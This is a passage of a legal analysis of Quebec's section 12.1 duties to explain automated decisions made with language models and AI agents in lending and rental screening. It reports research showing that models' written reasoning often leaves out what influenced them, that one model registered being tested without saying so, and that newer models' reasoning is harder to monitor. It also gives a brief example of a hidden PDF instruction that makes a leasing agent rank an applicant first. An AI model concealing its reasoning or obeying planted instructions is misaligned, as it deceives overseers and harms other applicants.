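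If a loan officer reads a one-page summary that the model wrote and really weighs the case before deciding, the decision isn't exclusively automated, so the applicant has no right to an explanation under section 12.1. But the officer can't weigh what the summary leaves out, such as the applicant's move to a better-paid job. She may also read something the model invented. OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators about a 2023 comparison that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3 per cent when it summarised a document, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Newer models make fewer factual errors, but an officer who sees only the summary is unlikely to catch those that remain.

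Rankings combine human and exclusively automated decisions. For example, an employer might have a model rank 400 applications and give the top 20 to a recruiter. The recruiter chooses among those 20, but nobody opens the other 380. Those 380 rejections look exclusively automated, and the employer would owe each of those applicants notice.

Even among the 20, the recruiter may exercise little independent judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates alongside simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers built the bias into the recommendations, so the experiment measures how much people defer to AI,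 not how biased real products are.

A lender that uses an OpenAI model must also follow OpenAI's rules. These prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and finance without human review, but allow them to use the models to support such decisions. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta notes that OpenAI gave the investigators little information about how it enforces the prohibition. If the lender complied by adding an employee whose review had a real effect on the decision, the applicant would lose her right to an explanation under section 12.1.

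### The personal information used

The old model used four figures, but the new one receives every line of the applicant's bank statements. The lender can't easily tell which lines affected the answer, so the safest course is to treat everything in the prompt (the text the model receives) as information "used". But an applicant could easily miss a wrong entry in a thirty-page printout, so the lender should provide the full record and point out the entries that its own tests show to be important.

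Many systems also use retrieval, which searches a company's files and adds passages that seem relevant to the model's input. The search might return a note about the applicant's complaint from 2022, or the record of another customer with the same name. She needs to see these passages to correct them. A later search could return different ones, so the lender has to save them when it makes the decision. Section 11 already requires it to keep the information used to make a decision for a year.

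The model could also have learned something about her in training, perhaps from an old forum post. OpenAI told the investigators that its models contain no index showing which data affected which parameters, so neither the lender nor OpenAI could look up what the model had learned about her. The lender can reduce the risk that such information affects the decision by removing her name and address before the model processes the file.

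Inferences are harder to deal with. Payments to a fertility clinic suggest that an applicant may be planning to have a child, though she never told the lender. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated models' internal activity into text and found traits that the context only implied, such as a user's gender or occupation. If the lender's model writes "appears to be planning a family", the lender holds that sentence and should disclose it. But the lender never sees an inference that exists only as numbers inside the model for a fraction of a second, so it has nothing to disclose.

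In its 2026 report, the Commission d'accès à l'information recommends adding inferences from profiling to the definition of personal information and treating the creation or inference of such information as a form of collection. Organisations' duties to inform people would then apply to inferences too. The Commission also recommends widening the definition beyond information that identifies someone, and requiring parental consent for algorithmic inferences about children under 14 unless the inferences clearly benefit the child.

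Treating inference as collection would probably affect the lender most, because a business may collect only the personal information it needs for its purpose. The lender can defend estimating the applicant's risk of default, but it could hardly show that it needs to know whether she is planning a family. The rule would work well for inferences that a company sets out to make or that its model writes down, but poorly for unwritten ones that nobody asked for and that nobody may know the model made. The proposals would need legislation.

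### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026 the CAI and the federal, British Columbian and Albertan privacy commissioners published the results of a joint investigation into ChatGPT that they had begun in 2023. The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

The regulators accepted OpenAI's purpose in developing ChatGPT but found that it had collected too much personal information from the web. Three of them also found that it lacked valid consent. The fourth, the CAI, concluded more narrowly that OpenAI had not sufficiently documented how it had informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the CAI considers the consent and retention issues unresolved, and the issues of purpose, individual rights and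 accountability conditionally resolved based on OpenAI's commitments.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) made four recommendations of its own in *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI should take reasonable steps to inform people, or obtain their consent where required, when it collects their data. It should warn users of the free web version in good time that it may review their chats and train models on them, and should turn such training off by default. If it keeps personal information as a historical reference, it should tell users, or else destroy or anonymise the information.

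The accuracy findings are more useful to a lender. OpenAI had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about individuals. When it later tested other models with questions about people and no web search, their accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent. GPT-5-Thinking, a newer model, did far better, with a hallucination rate of 3.7 per cent when writing biographies without web search and 1.0 per cent with it. These tests measure what a model can produce from memory or the web, not how well it reads a loan file.

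The other three regulators found that OpenAI had breached their accuracy rules. The CAI made no finding, because Quebec's section 11 requires accuracy only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about someone, and the CAI saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information that way. By contrast, if the lender's model invented a bankruptcy and the software refused the applicant because of it, the lender would have used false information to make a decision.

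The investigation did not cover what OpenAI's business customers do with its models, and none of its seven issues concerned automated decisions. It therefore offers no guidance on notice or explanations under section 12.1. The report mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called ChatGPT a "black box", and criticises the company for not making this clear enough to organisations that use it, but the CAI made no finding on that issue.

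### Thirteen refusals in twenty runs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same file can produce different answers. For example, the lender might run the applicant's file 20 times and get 13 refusals and 7 approvals, but she received the result of only one run.

Thirteen refusals in 20 runs is 65 per cent, but with so few runs the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. So the lender can't be confident that the model would refuse her more often than not.

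This makes "the reasons" difficult to state. Her short time in the job and her debts may have made a refusal more likely, but they were also in the file in the seven runs that ended in approval. Chance made the difference, so the lender would have to mention it in an honest letter. The written reasons may vary as well. If eight of the refusals list her job first and five list her debts first, the lender could pick whichever sounds better.

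Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, which hides how close the alternatives were. If "refuse" has a probability of 51 per cent and "approve" 49 per cent, the lender will consistently refuse the applicant, though a slight rewording of the prompt might reverse the answer.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many arrive at the same time, and the batch size affects how the computer rounds its calculations. After the team rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 texts matched. A lender that runs its own model could make the same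 change, but one that rents a model depends on its supplier to make it.

The lender could also take the majority of five runs. If the true refusal rate is 65 per cent, this would still approve the applicant about 24 per cent of the time. A better rule would send every file with mixed results to a loan officer.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even if all 20 runs gave the same answer and the same reasons, those reasons might not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in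 only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several leading models decide which job candidates to interview, varying the signs of race and gender. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, even with an instruction to avoid bias, which earlier studies had suggested was enough. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bias also appeared when the only clue was a subtle one, such as a college affiliation, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it. An employer that copied this reasoning into a letter to a candidate would have left out race or gender, which Quebec's law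 requires it to disclose if it was a principal factor in the decision.

Lenders cannot assume that bias will always favor the same group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, a 2024 paper by Donald Bowen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which models recommended refusing Black mortgage applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. In that experiment, instructing the models to be unbiased did close the gap in approvals.

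Some influences on a model's decision would not occur to an applicant. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), by Jiannan Xu and colleagues, simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the model the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own.

Asking the model for its reasons after it has answered is even riskier. It then generates a new text based on the file and the answer "refuse". The lender can test this explanation by replacing "refuse" with "approve" and asking again. If the model produces an equally convincing case for approval, neither explanation is good evidence of what caused the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat better evidence, because it can at least affect the answer.

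However, that earlier reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither result is about credit, but both give lenders reason to doubt explanations copied from a model's output.

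### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team. The lender probably won't be able to explain fully why its model wrote "refuse" any time soon.

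Partial accounts of what happens inside a model are improving. The method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two language models. One describes a snapshot of the studied model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt snapshot match the original. The descriptions became more informative during training, and in one safety audit they showed that Claude had registered that it was being tested, although it had not written that it was.

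However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. The lender would also need access to the model's internal activity, which it would have with a downloadable model but usually would not have with a rented one. A description might show that the model had registered the applicant's sex without showing that this affected the refusal.

Karvonen and Marks came closer to showing a cause. They found the internal patterns that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them, and the differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the patterns had influenced the results. But they knew what to look for. A lender using the same technique would not learn that its model penalises people who shop at pawnbrokers unless someone had thought to test for that.

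### What a lender could still do

The simplest solution is to use the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and time in her job from her documents, and to make the decision with a scorecard. She could check the extracted figures, and the lender could explain a refusal by showing where she lost points.

If the lender still wants the language model to decide, it should write down its lending criteria and use the same prompt, settings and model version for everyone. It should log each prompt, retrieved passage and answer. It can then change one fact at a time and see how often the result changes. Twenty runs would be too few, because a fall from 13 refusals to 9 could easily be chance. With 200 runs of each version, the results might look like this:

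| Change to the applicant's file | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 130 |
| 18 months in her job instead of four | 40 |
| Debts of $11,000 instead of $19,000 | 90 |
| Credit score of 700 instead of 640 | 126 |
| A different first name | 131 |

Her time in the job mattered most, followed by her debts. The small differences for the credit score and first name could be due to chance. These results are better evidence than the model's own paragraph because they show what changes its answers. They can still miss facts that the lender never thought to change and facts that matter only in combination. Attribution methods are meant to address the problem of combinations.

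At one cent a run, the 1,000 runs would cost $10, about the same as a 20-minute review by a loan officer.

The lender should run these tests soon after the decision, because section 12.1 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation and suppliers withdraw models. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Without these tests, an applicant who asks after the model is withdrawn would get an explanation based on old logs or a different model.

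With complete logs, the lender could probably meet the duty to disclose the personal information it used, except for inferences the lender never saw. The tests should be enough to identify the principal factors, and the "parameters" would include the lending criteria and the rule for handling mixed results. No court or regulator has confirmed this. A lender that forwarded the model's stated reasons without testing them would not know whether it had complied.

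Of the disclosures section 12.1 requires, "the reasons" remain the hardest to provide. If the model refuses the applicant on every run and the tests support the stated criteria, the lender can explain the refusal reasonably well. If the model approves her in 35 per cent of runs, the lender can explain why she was at risk of a refusal but not why she got one. Section 12.1 makes no exception for technology that is hard to explain, so the lender should have a loan officer decide that application.

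## Decisions made by AI agents

A lender that sends a language model one file and receives one answer can save both. Keeping such a record is harder with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps to reach a goal, using tools such as databases, search engines and email. The agent's model usually chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one, so two applicants may go through different procedures.

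Many agents work in groups. CNIL and CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a July note by the French regulator and an advisory council on AI, describes a common arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, takes instructions in ordinary language and passes work to specialised agents, which can call on outside services. Each agent has a context, which holds the exchanges and results of the current task and disappears when the task ends. Each agent also has a memory, which carries over to later tasks.

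The regulators' papers on AI agents are early thinking, not binding rules. *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco, 2026) describes the French note as exploratory. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the January 2026 report from the ICO, the UK regulator, states that it is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations".

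### A leasing agent in Montréal

Suppose the woman who could not get a loan now wants to rent a flat for $1,300 a month. The landlord, a company with several hundred flats, has told its AI leasing agent to find reliable tenants who can afford the rent. Sixty people apply. The agent asks some of them for missing documents and closes the files of six who do not reply within 48 hours. It orders credit reports on the other 54, searches for their names in the published decisions of Quebec's housing tribunal, and ranks them. It books viewings for the top ten and rejects the other 44 by email, including the woman, who ranked 17th. A leasing manager meets the ten and chooses a tenant.

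The table shows which steps are probably automated decisions about a person. The California entries are for a landlord large enough to be covered by the rules, in cases where the state's exemption for credit reports does not apply.

| Step | Quebec | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing documents | No | No | No |
| Closes six incomplete files | Yes | Possibly | Probably |
| Orders credit reports on everyone left | Probably not | No | No |
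| Ranks 54 people | Yes, for the 44 it rejects | Probably, if the ranking settles who is rejected | Only as part of the rejections |
| Rejects 44 people | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Books ten viewings | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Manager chooses a tenant | No | No | No |

The ranking may count as a separate decision under the GDPR because the SCHUFA ruling treated a score as the decision when someone else relied heavily on it. The European entries are uncertain because losing one flat among many may not affect a person as seriously as being refused a loan, though it might in a city with very few vacancies.

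An agent that orders a credit report on everyone is applying a general rule, not making a choice about a person. Ordering reports only on people who had moved often would single them out and look much more like a decision.

### Fifty rejections and no obvious moment for notice

The landlord does not owe a notice for each of the hundreds of steps the agent may take. The decisions that matter most are the 50 that ended someone's chance at the flat without an employee taking part. For 44 of these applicants, the landlord can put the notice in the rejection email. The other six may never hear from the landlord again, because the agent closed their files without sending one. The landlord could notify them in the reminder about missing documents, by saying that its software will automatically close the application if nothing arrives within 48 hours.

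European and Californian law require notice earlier, so the landlord has to describe the processing before the agent has planned it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that future agents may seek out new personal information without a person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose. If the landlord's notice mentions income and credit reports, and the agent decides on its own to search tribunal decisions, the notice is wrong by the time the applicant gets her answer.

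The landlord can avoid this by limiting the agent to the sources in its notice. The ICO likewise says an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information has recommended that a law or regulation specify what information is necessary in common situations, such as renting a home. A landlord could also use such a list to decide which of the agent's tools to switch off.

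### When a manager approves a batch

Suppose instead that the manager has to approve the rejections before the agent sends them. The agent shows her a list of 44 names, each with a one-line reason, and an "approve all" button. She looks through the list for six minutes, about eight seconds per person, and presses the button.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by the Spanish regulator AEPD, says that a reviewer needs enough time for each decision she is responsible for. Eight seconds would not be enough. The CNIL and CIANum confirm that the European rule against token approval also applies to agents.

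The manager could do better by splitting the list. Suppose 25 of the 44 earn too little under a fixed income rule, and the other 19 depend on judgement. At five minutes each, she could read the 19 files in 95 minutes, which costs the landlord $47.50 if she earns $30 an hour. The landlord could leave the first 25 to the software and tell those people that no employee took part, which is more honest than treating the whole batch as reviewed.

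There is also a security reason for having someone check the agent's actions. The AEPD describes a "rule of 2", borrowed from cybersecurity, under which an agent should not combine all three of the following without supervision:

- processing material from outside that nobody has checked;
- access to sensitive information;
- the ability to act automatically.

An AI leasing agent reads documents that strangers upload, handles credit reports and sends rejections. One applicant could hide an instruction in a PDF telling the agent to rank her first, and another applicant would lose a viewing as a result. An explanation that listed only the second applicant's shortcomings would not explain why they lost it.

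In its *Guide sur l'utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle agentique* (2026), Quebec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique tells public bodies to have a person approve any action with a significant effect before an AI agent carries it out. The supervision must not be symbolic, so that person needs enough information to understand the action and to accept, change or refuse it. The agent should never act alone in a case that involves someone's rights or an administrative decision.

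This is sensible advice, but a public body that followed it carefully would seldom owe anyone an explanation under section 65.2, which the guide does not mention.

### When a manager only sets the goal

The landlord's manager did not make all the decisions just by telling the agent what kind of tenant to find. Someone also chose the lender's 10 per cent limit, and that did not make each refusal a human decision. If setting a goal were enough, hardly any decision would be exclusively automated.

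The goal affects the explanation more. An agent cannot rank 54 people by "reliable" without turning the word into criteria it can check. Suppose it chooses an income of at least three times the rent, at least six months in the same job, and no cases at the housing tribunal. Three times the rent is $46,800 a year, so the applicant narrowly meets the income requirement with $48,000, but she fails the job requirement because she has been in hers for only four months.

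The manager never saw these criteria. The ICO points out that people can describe tasks to language models far less specifically than traditional programming requires, and that an agent may misinterpret its instructions. The criteria may well count as "parameters" that the landlord must disclose on request under section 12.1, even though no employee wrote them. To avoid surprises, a landlord should have the agent propose its criteria first, and then fix them for all 60 applicants.

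### Reasons spread over tools and memory

When the applicant asks why she was rejected, the information needed to answer her is in several places. Her income came from the application form and her credit score from the bureau. A search agent found a tribunal decision about unpaid rent, but it concerned another woman with the same name. The agent saved a note, "previous dispute with landlord", in a memory that all the agents share, and the ranking agent read only that note.

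The ICO gives a similar example, in which a lettings company's system judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information. The ICO expects such errors to become harder to trace as agents choose among many more sources and draw their own inferences from them. An error in an agent's memory can also affect later decisions, because it will still be there if the applicant tries for another of the landlord's flats next month.

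Correcting the note may not be enough, because other agents may have copied it. The CNIL and CIANum point out that a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where the system stored it, whether another component received it, or which organisation to ask. They also warn that separate memories can become inconsistent, so that an old error remains in one of them.

The context has the opposite problem, because it disappears when the task ends. An agent that worked exactly as the French note describes could break the one-year retention rule in section 11 of Quebec's private-sector act every time it finished ranking applicants.

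French and Spanish regulators nevertheless want agents' memories to be small and short-lived, to protect privacy. The landlord can satisfy both demands by letting the agent's working memory expire after a few weeks while a separate archive, which the agent cannot read or change, holds the record of each decision for the year.

### What the record has to show

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wants public bodies to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct the original request, the sources and data used, the tools called, each step and its result, any human approval, and any errors. The agent must not be able to alter or delete the logs. The AEPD adds to this list the settings needed to repeat a decision, including those that control the model's randomness.

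The CNIL and CIANum propose a similar trace for each task, showing the personal data, agents and outside services involved, their exchanges and the order of events. But they would give it to the agent's user, in this case the landlord, so the applicant would still have to rely on her own right to an explanation.

For her, the record might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Application received: income $48,000, four months in job |
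| 09:03 | Credit report ordered; score 640 |
| 09:05 | Tribunal decisions searched by name; one match; date of birth and address not compared |
| 09:06 | "Previous dispute with landlord" saved to shared memory |
| 11:40 | Ranked 17th of 54 |
| 11:41 | Rejection sent; no employee involved |

The record shows what the agent did but not which facts affected the ranking most. As with the lender's language model, the landlord has to find this out by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the ranking. Suppose the applicant rises to sixth when the tribunal note is removed, but only to 14th when her time in her job is changed to a year. The note was then the main factor, because she would have had a viewing without it.

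A replay works only if the landlord has saved what each tool returned. If the agent runs the search again in March, the tribunal may have published new decisions, and the credit score may have changed. The landlord should therefore give the agent the saved results instead of letting it collect new ones. The AEPD notes that the same input can lead an agent to take very different sequences of actions over time, so the landlord should also repeat the replay to see how much the ranking varies by chance.

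With the record and the replays, the landlord could write:

> Our software rejected your application, and no employee took part. It used your income ($48,000), your time in your job (four months), your credit score (640) and a housing tribunal decision about unpaid rent. The tribunal decision lowered your ranking most, followed by your short time in the job. We offered viewings to the ten highest-ranked applicants, and you were 17th. You have the right to have this information corrected.

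She would see at once that the tribunal decision was not about her. A letter that mentioned only "rental history" might have puzzled her.

Finding the decisive step is harder in longer records. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested automated methods on logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the agent and step that caused each failure. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the right step only 14.2 per cent of the time. In *TRAIL* (2025), Darshan Deshpande and colleagues had language models find and classify errors in 148 agent records, and the best model scored 11 per cent.

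Newer models would probably do better on both tests. The tests also concern failed tasks rather than rejected applicants, and a landlord reading six log entries has a much easier job than an engineer reading six hundred. Still, they show that even a complete record has to be interpreted.

### Several companies and one rejection

Suppose the landlord rents the AI leasing agent from a software supplier, the supplier uses another company's language model, and a credit bureau provides the scores. The applicant has dealt only with the landlord, and it is usually the landlord who owes her an explanation.

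Under the GDPR, this follows from the distinction between a controller, which determines why and how an organisation uses personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD applies the distinction to each service an agent uses. A service that only supplies opening hours has no data protection role. A company that provides the whole agent is normally a processor, and so is a service that receives personal data to carry out part of the task. An organisation that shares data it holds for its own purposes, as a credit bureau does, is a separate controller. The AEPD says the test is the same as if an employee had contacted these companies.

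Section 12.1 of Quebec's law places the duty to explain an automated decision on the business that uses personal information to make it. A landlord, for example, uses the information even if a supplier's computers process it. The Commission d'accès à l'information has asked for clearer rules on who is ultimately responsible for a privacy impact assessment when several parties are involved, and it proposes the organisation with legal custody of the information. The same rule would work well for explanations.

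| Arrangement | Quebec | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord runs its own agent | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Supplier runs the agent for the landlord | Landlord | Landlord, with the supplier's help | Landlord |
| Agent almost always follows a screening company's score | Landlord; unclear for the screening company | Screening company for the score, landlord for the rejection | Landlord |
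| Supplier keeps its own list of risky tenants for all its clients | Landlord, and possibly the supplier | Landlord, and probably the supplier | Landlord |

The last arrangement is most likely to leave the applicant without a proper answer. If the supplier saves "previous dispute with landlord" to a list that forty other landlords use, she may receive forty rejections. Each landlord can tell her that the list counted against her, but only the supplier can explain where the entry came from and remove it.

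Agents from different companies may also exchange messages directly. The ICO expects these exchanges to become harder for people to observe, which would make it difficult to trace where information went. For example, a landlord whose agent exchanged messages with another company's agent could not explain those messages if neither side saved them.

### When the supplier holds the logs

A landlord that uses an AI agent to screen rental applications may owe a rejected applicant an explanation but lack the records to give one. Suppose the agent's supplier deletes detailed logs after 14 days and treats the agent's instructions as a trade secret. If the applicant asks for an explanation on day 20, the landlord has only her form and a copy of the rejection email.

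Section 12.1 makes no exception for this. Quebec's private-sector act also applies to information that someone else keeps for a business, so the landlord cannot simply send her to the supplier. But the act does not expressly require a supplier to help its client write an explanation. The GDPR is better here, because Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the processor to help the controller respond to people exercising their rights.

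Section 18.3 of Quebec's rules requires a written contract with a supplier to include measures ensuring that the supplier does not keep personal information after the contract ends. A landlord that changes suppliers three months after rejecting an applicant could therefore lose records it has to keep for another nine months, unless it copies them first.

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A leasing agent that assesses people's creditworthiness might qualify as high-risk. The landlord whose supplier keeps logs for 14 days could then correctly say that it never controlled them. The Act will also require the provider to keep the logs it controls, but this helps the applicant only if the landlord can get them.

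The landlord therefore needs to settle this before it signs. The contract should require the supplier to provide a copy of each decision's record, including what the tools returned, as soon as the agent finishes, and to tell the landlord when it changes the model. A small landlord may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large software company, but it can choose a different product or use the agent only to gather documents.

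### When the agent belongs to the applicant

The applicant might have her own agent that searches listings, discards unsuitable flats and sends applications. If it discards a flat because the owner, Mr Roy, has bad reviews, he loses a possible tenant through an automated decision but has no right to know why. Quebec's private-sector act and California's rules apply only to businesses, and the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. The AEPD's guide excludes domestic use, although it notes that other legal duties may apply.

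This seems fair when one person is choosing where to live, but less obviously fair if a million people use the same assistant and it rejects Mr Roy's flats for all of them. The company behind the assistant is a business, unlike a tenant, and it then has far more influence over him than any single tenant does.

The assistant can also make decisions about its own user. If it hides a flat from her because it infers that she cannot afford it, she may never know the flat existed. The CNIL and CIANum accept that an agent acting for someone may make decisions with legal effects on that person, and that some of these could fall under Article 22. In Quebec, the assistant's supplier would be the natural party to notify her and explain the decision, since it runs a business and uses her information. The supplier could argue that she made the choice herself by telling the assistant what to look for.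 That argument is convincing if she set a maximum rent of $1,300, but not if the assistant worked out a limit from her bank statements.

If a renter's AI assistant applies for a flat and the landlord's AI agent rejects her, the landlord still owes her an explanation. The list of information used in the decision would be especially helpful, because her own assistant may have made a mistake, such as entering her income as $4,800 instead of $48,000.

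A rental applicant may never see the notice if an AI assistant reads her email for her. The landlord's AI agent may send a rejection email containing the full notice, which her assistant summarises as "flat no longer available". The landlord has probably met its duty by writing to the address she gave, but she will not know that software rejected her or that she can ask why. No court or regulator seems to have considered this situation yet.

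### Whether good records are enough

The case for keeping the existing duties is that agents change how organisations carry out a task, not who is responsible for it. The CNIL and CIANum think the GDPR's principles remain sound, even though agents make several of them harder to apply. The ICO found that an agent's design affects how the law applies and how easily people can use their rights, so a landlord whose agent uses fixed sources, fixed criteria and a protected archive can avoid most of the problems. That agent's decisions could even be easier to explain than a human clerk's, because a clerk rarely records why she put an application at the bottom of the pile, and nobody can repeat her decision with one fact changed.

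The counterargument is that the law requires an explanation but not the records needed to produce one. Section 11 protects the information used in a decision, which may not include the search that found the wrong tribunal case or the criteria the agent invented. The landlord would learn that these records were missing only when someone asked for an explanation. The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests they may need other agents to do it. It adds that dividing work among specialised agents can improve accuracy but make it harder to see where a decision was made.

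Better records also do nothing for applicants whose files a manager has really read, since section 12.1 does not cover those decisions.

The existing duties look workable for an AI leasing agent that uses four sources and acts for one company, but much less so for an assistant that picks its own sources and deals with other companies' agents. Quebec could close part of the gap by requiring organisations to record the steps behind an automated decision, as well as the information used, and by requiring suppliers to hand over those records.

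Regulators have so far preferred to give advice. The French paper calls for the European Data Protection Board to issue recommendations for companies that build or use agents, and sector-specific guidance on when Article 22 applies. Quebec's regulator has told employers to avoid fully automated decisions that significantly affect employees, according to Torys' *Quebec privacy regulator identifies best practices for the use of AI* (2025). The regulator put such decisions in the same category as analysing workers' emotions. Section 12.1 still allows these decisions, so an employer can let an agent reject a leave request if the employer meets the section's duties.

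## Penalties, complaints and compliance in Quebec

Suppose the Montréal lender ignores section 12.1 by not telling the applicant that software rejected her application, not answering when she asks why, and not letting her contest the decision with a person. Quebec's private-sector act allows fines of millions of dollars, but the CAI had not imposed any administrative penalties by 31 March 2026. The act is least clear about penalties for refusing to explain, which is probably the failure that matters most to the applicant.

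### Penalties, prosecutions, orders and damages

The official text of the act, LégisQuébec's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*, contains four sanctions that could apply to a company.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Amount for a company | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative monetary penalty | An official whom the CAI designates | Up to $10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Two years from the breach |
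| Penal fine | A court, after the CAI prosecutes | $15,000 to $25 million, or up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is greater | Five years from the offence |
| Order to fix the problem | The CAI's oversight division | None, but disobeying is an offence | None in the act |
| Punitive damages | A court, when the injured person sues | At least $1,000 | None in the act |

The percentages matter only for large companies. Two per cent of turnover exceeds $10 million only when turnover is above $500 million a year, so a lender with a turnover of $40 million would face the $10 million ceiling. Penal fines double for a repeat offence, and a director who authorised the offence is also personally liable. The CAI can prosecute after it has imposed an administrative penalty, but it cannot impose a penalty once it has begun a prosecution over the same facts.

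An order may be more useful to the applicant than a fine, because it can make the lender change its practice. The lender has 30 days to contest an order before the Court of Québec, but normally has to obey it in the meantime. If the lender does not obey, the CAI can publish a notice to warn the public, or file the order with the Superior Court, which gives the order the force of a judgment.

The English wording of this power may have a gap, because it allows orders after an inquiry into the "collection, retention or communication" of personal information but does not mention use. The lender could argue that the power therefore does not cover section 12.1, which is about using information to make a decision. The CAI could reply that the lender also collected and kept the information for that purpose, and that the act lets the CAI investigate any matter relating to the protection of personal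 information.

To win punitive damages, the applicant would have to show that the lender infringed her rights intentionally or through gross fault, and that the infringement injured her. If the lender would have refused her anyway, she may struggle to show how the missing notice harmed her. Her case would be stronger if an explanation would have revealed a mistake in her file. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover the $1,000 minimum, but if a court awarded that amount to each of 3,000 customers in a class action, the lender would owe $3 million.

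### Whether the penalty list covers a refusal to explain

Section 90.1 lists the breaches that can lead to an administrative penalty. One entry covers a business that, in violation of section 12.1, "does not inform the person concerned" by a fully automated decision or gives her no opportunity to submit observations. The entry clearly covers the lender's missing notice and its failure to provide a reviewer, but it does not mention explanations.

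A loan applicant can argue that the penalty for failing to inform also covers the duty to explain. Section 12.1 uses the same verb for that duty, since the business must, on request, "also inform the person concerned" of the information used and the reasons. On this reading, a lender that ignores the applicant's request has failed to inform her, and the penalty would apply to all of section 12.1, which consists of two duties to inform and one to hear observations.

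The lender could answer that courts should read a list of punishable breaches narrowly. The next entry punishes credit bureaus that contravene "any of" seven named sections, which shows that the legislature could cover everything in a section when it wanted to. The French version, as reproduced in Osler's *Loi 25*, does not settle the matter because it too refers only to informing the person and letting her present observations.

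The applicant's reading seems better when a lender does not respond at all. It is weaker when the lender gives a vague reply, such as "your risk was too high", because the lender has then informed her of something and the dispute is about whether it was enough.

Penal fines are even less likely to apply directly. Section 91, which lists the offences, does not mention section 12.1. It does penalize anyone who "uses" personal information in contravention of the law, and a prosecutor could argue that this covers an unexplained decision. But section 90.1 has the same wording on unlawful use and also lists breaches of section 12.1 separately, which would have been unnecessary if unlawful use already covered them.

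However, the lender would commit an offence if it disobeyed a CAI order to explain its refusals or gave investigators false information.

| What the lender did | Administrative penalty | Penal fine without a prior order |
|---|---|---|
| Never said that software decided | Yes | Doubtful |
| Gave her no one to comment to | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ignored her request for an explanation | Probably | Doubtful |
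| Gave a vague explanation | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Deleted her data after three months | Yes | Yes |
| Did not disclose its profiling technology under section 8.1 | Not named | Not named |

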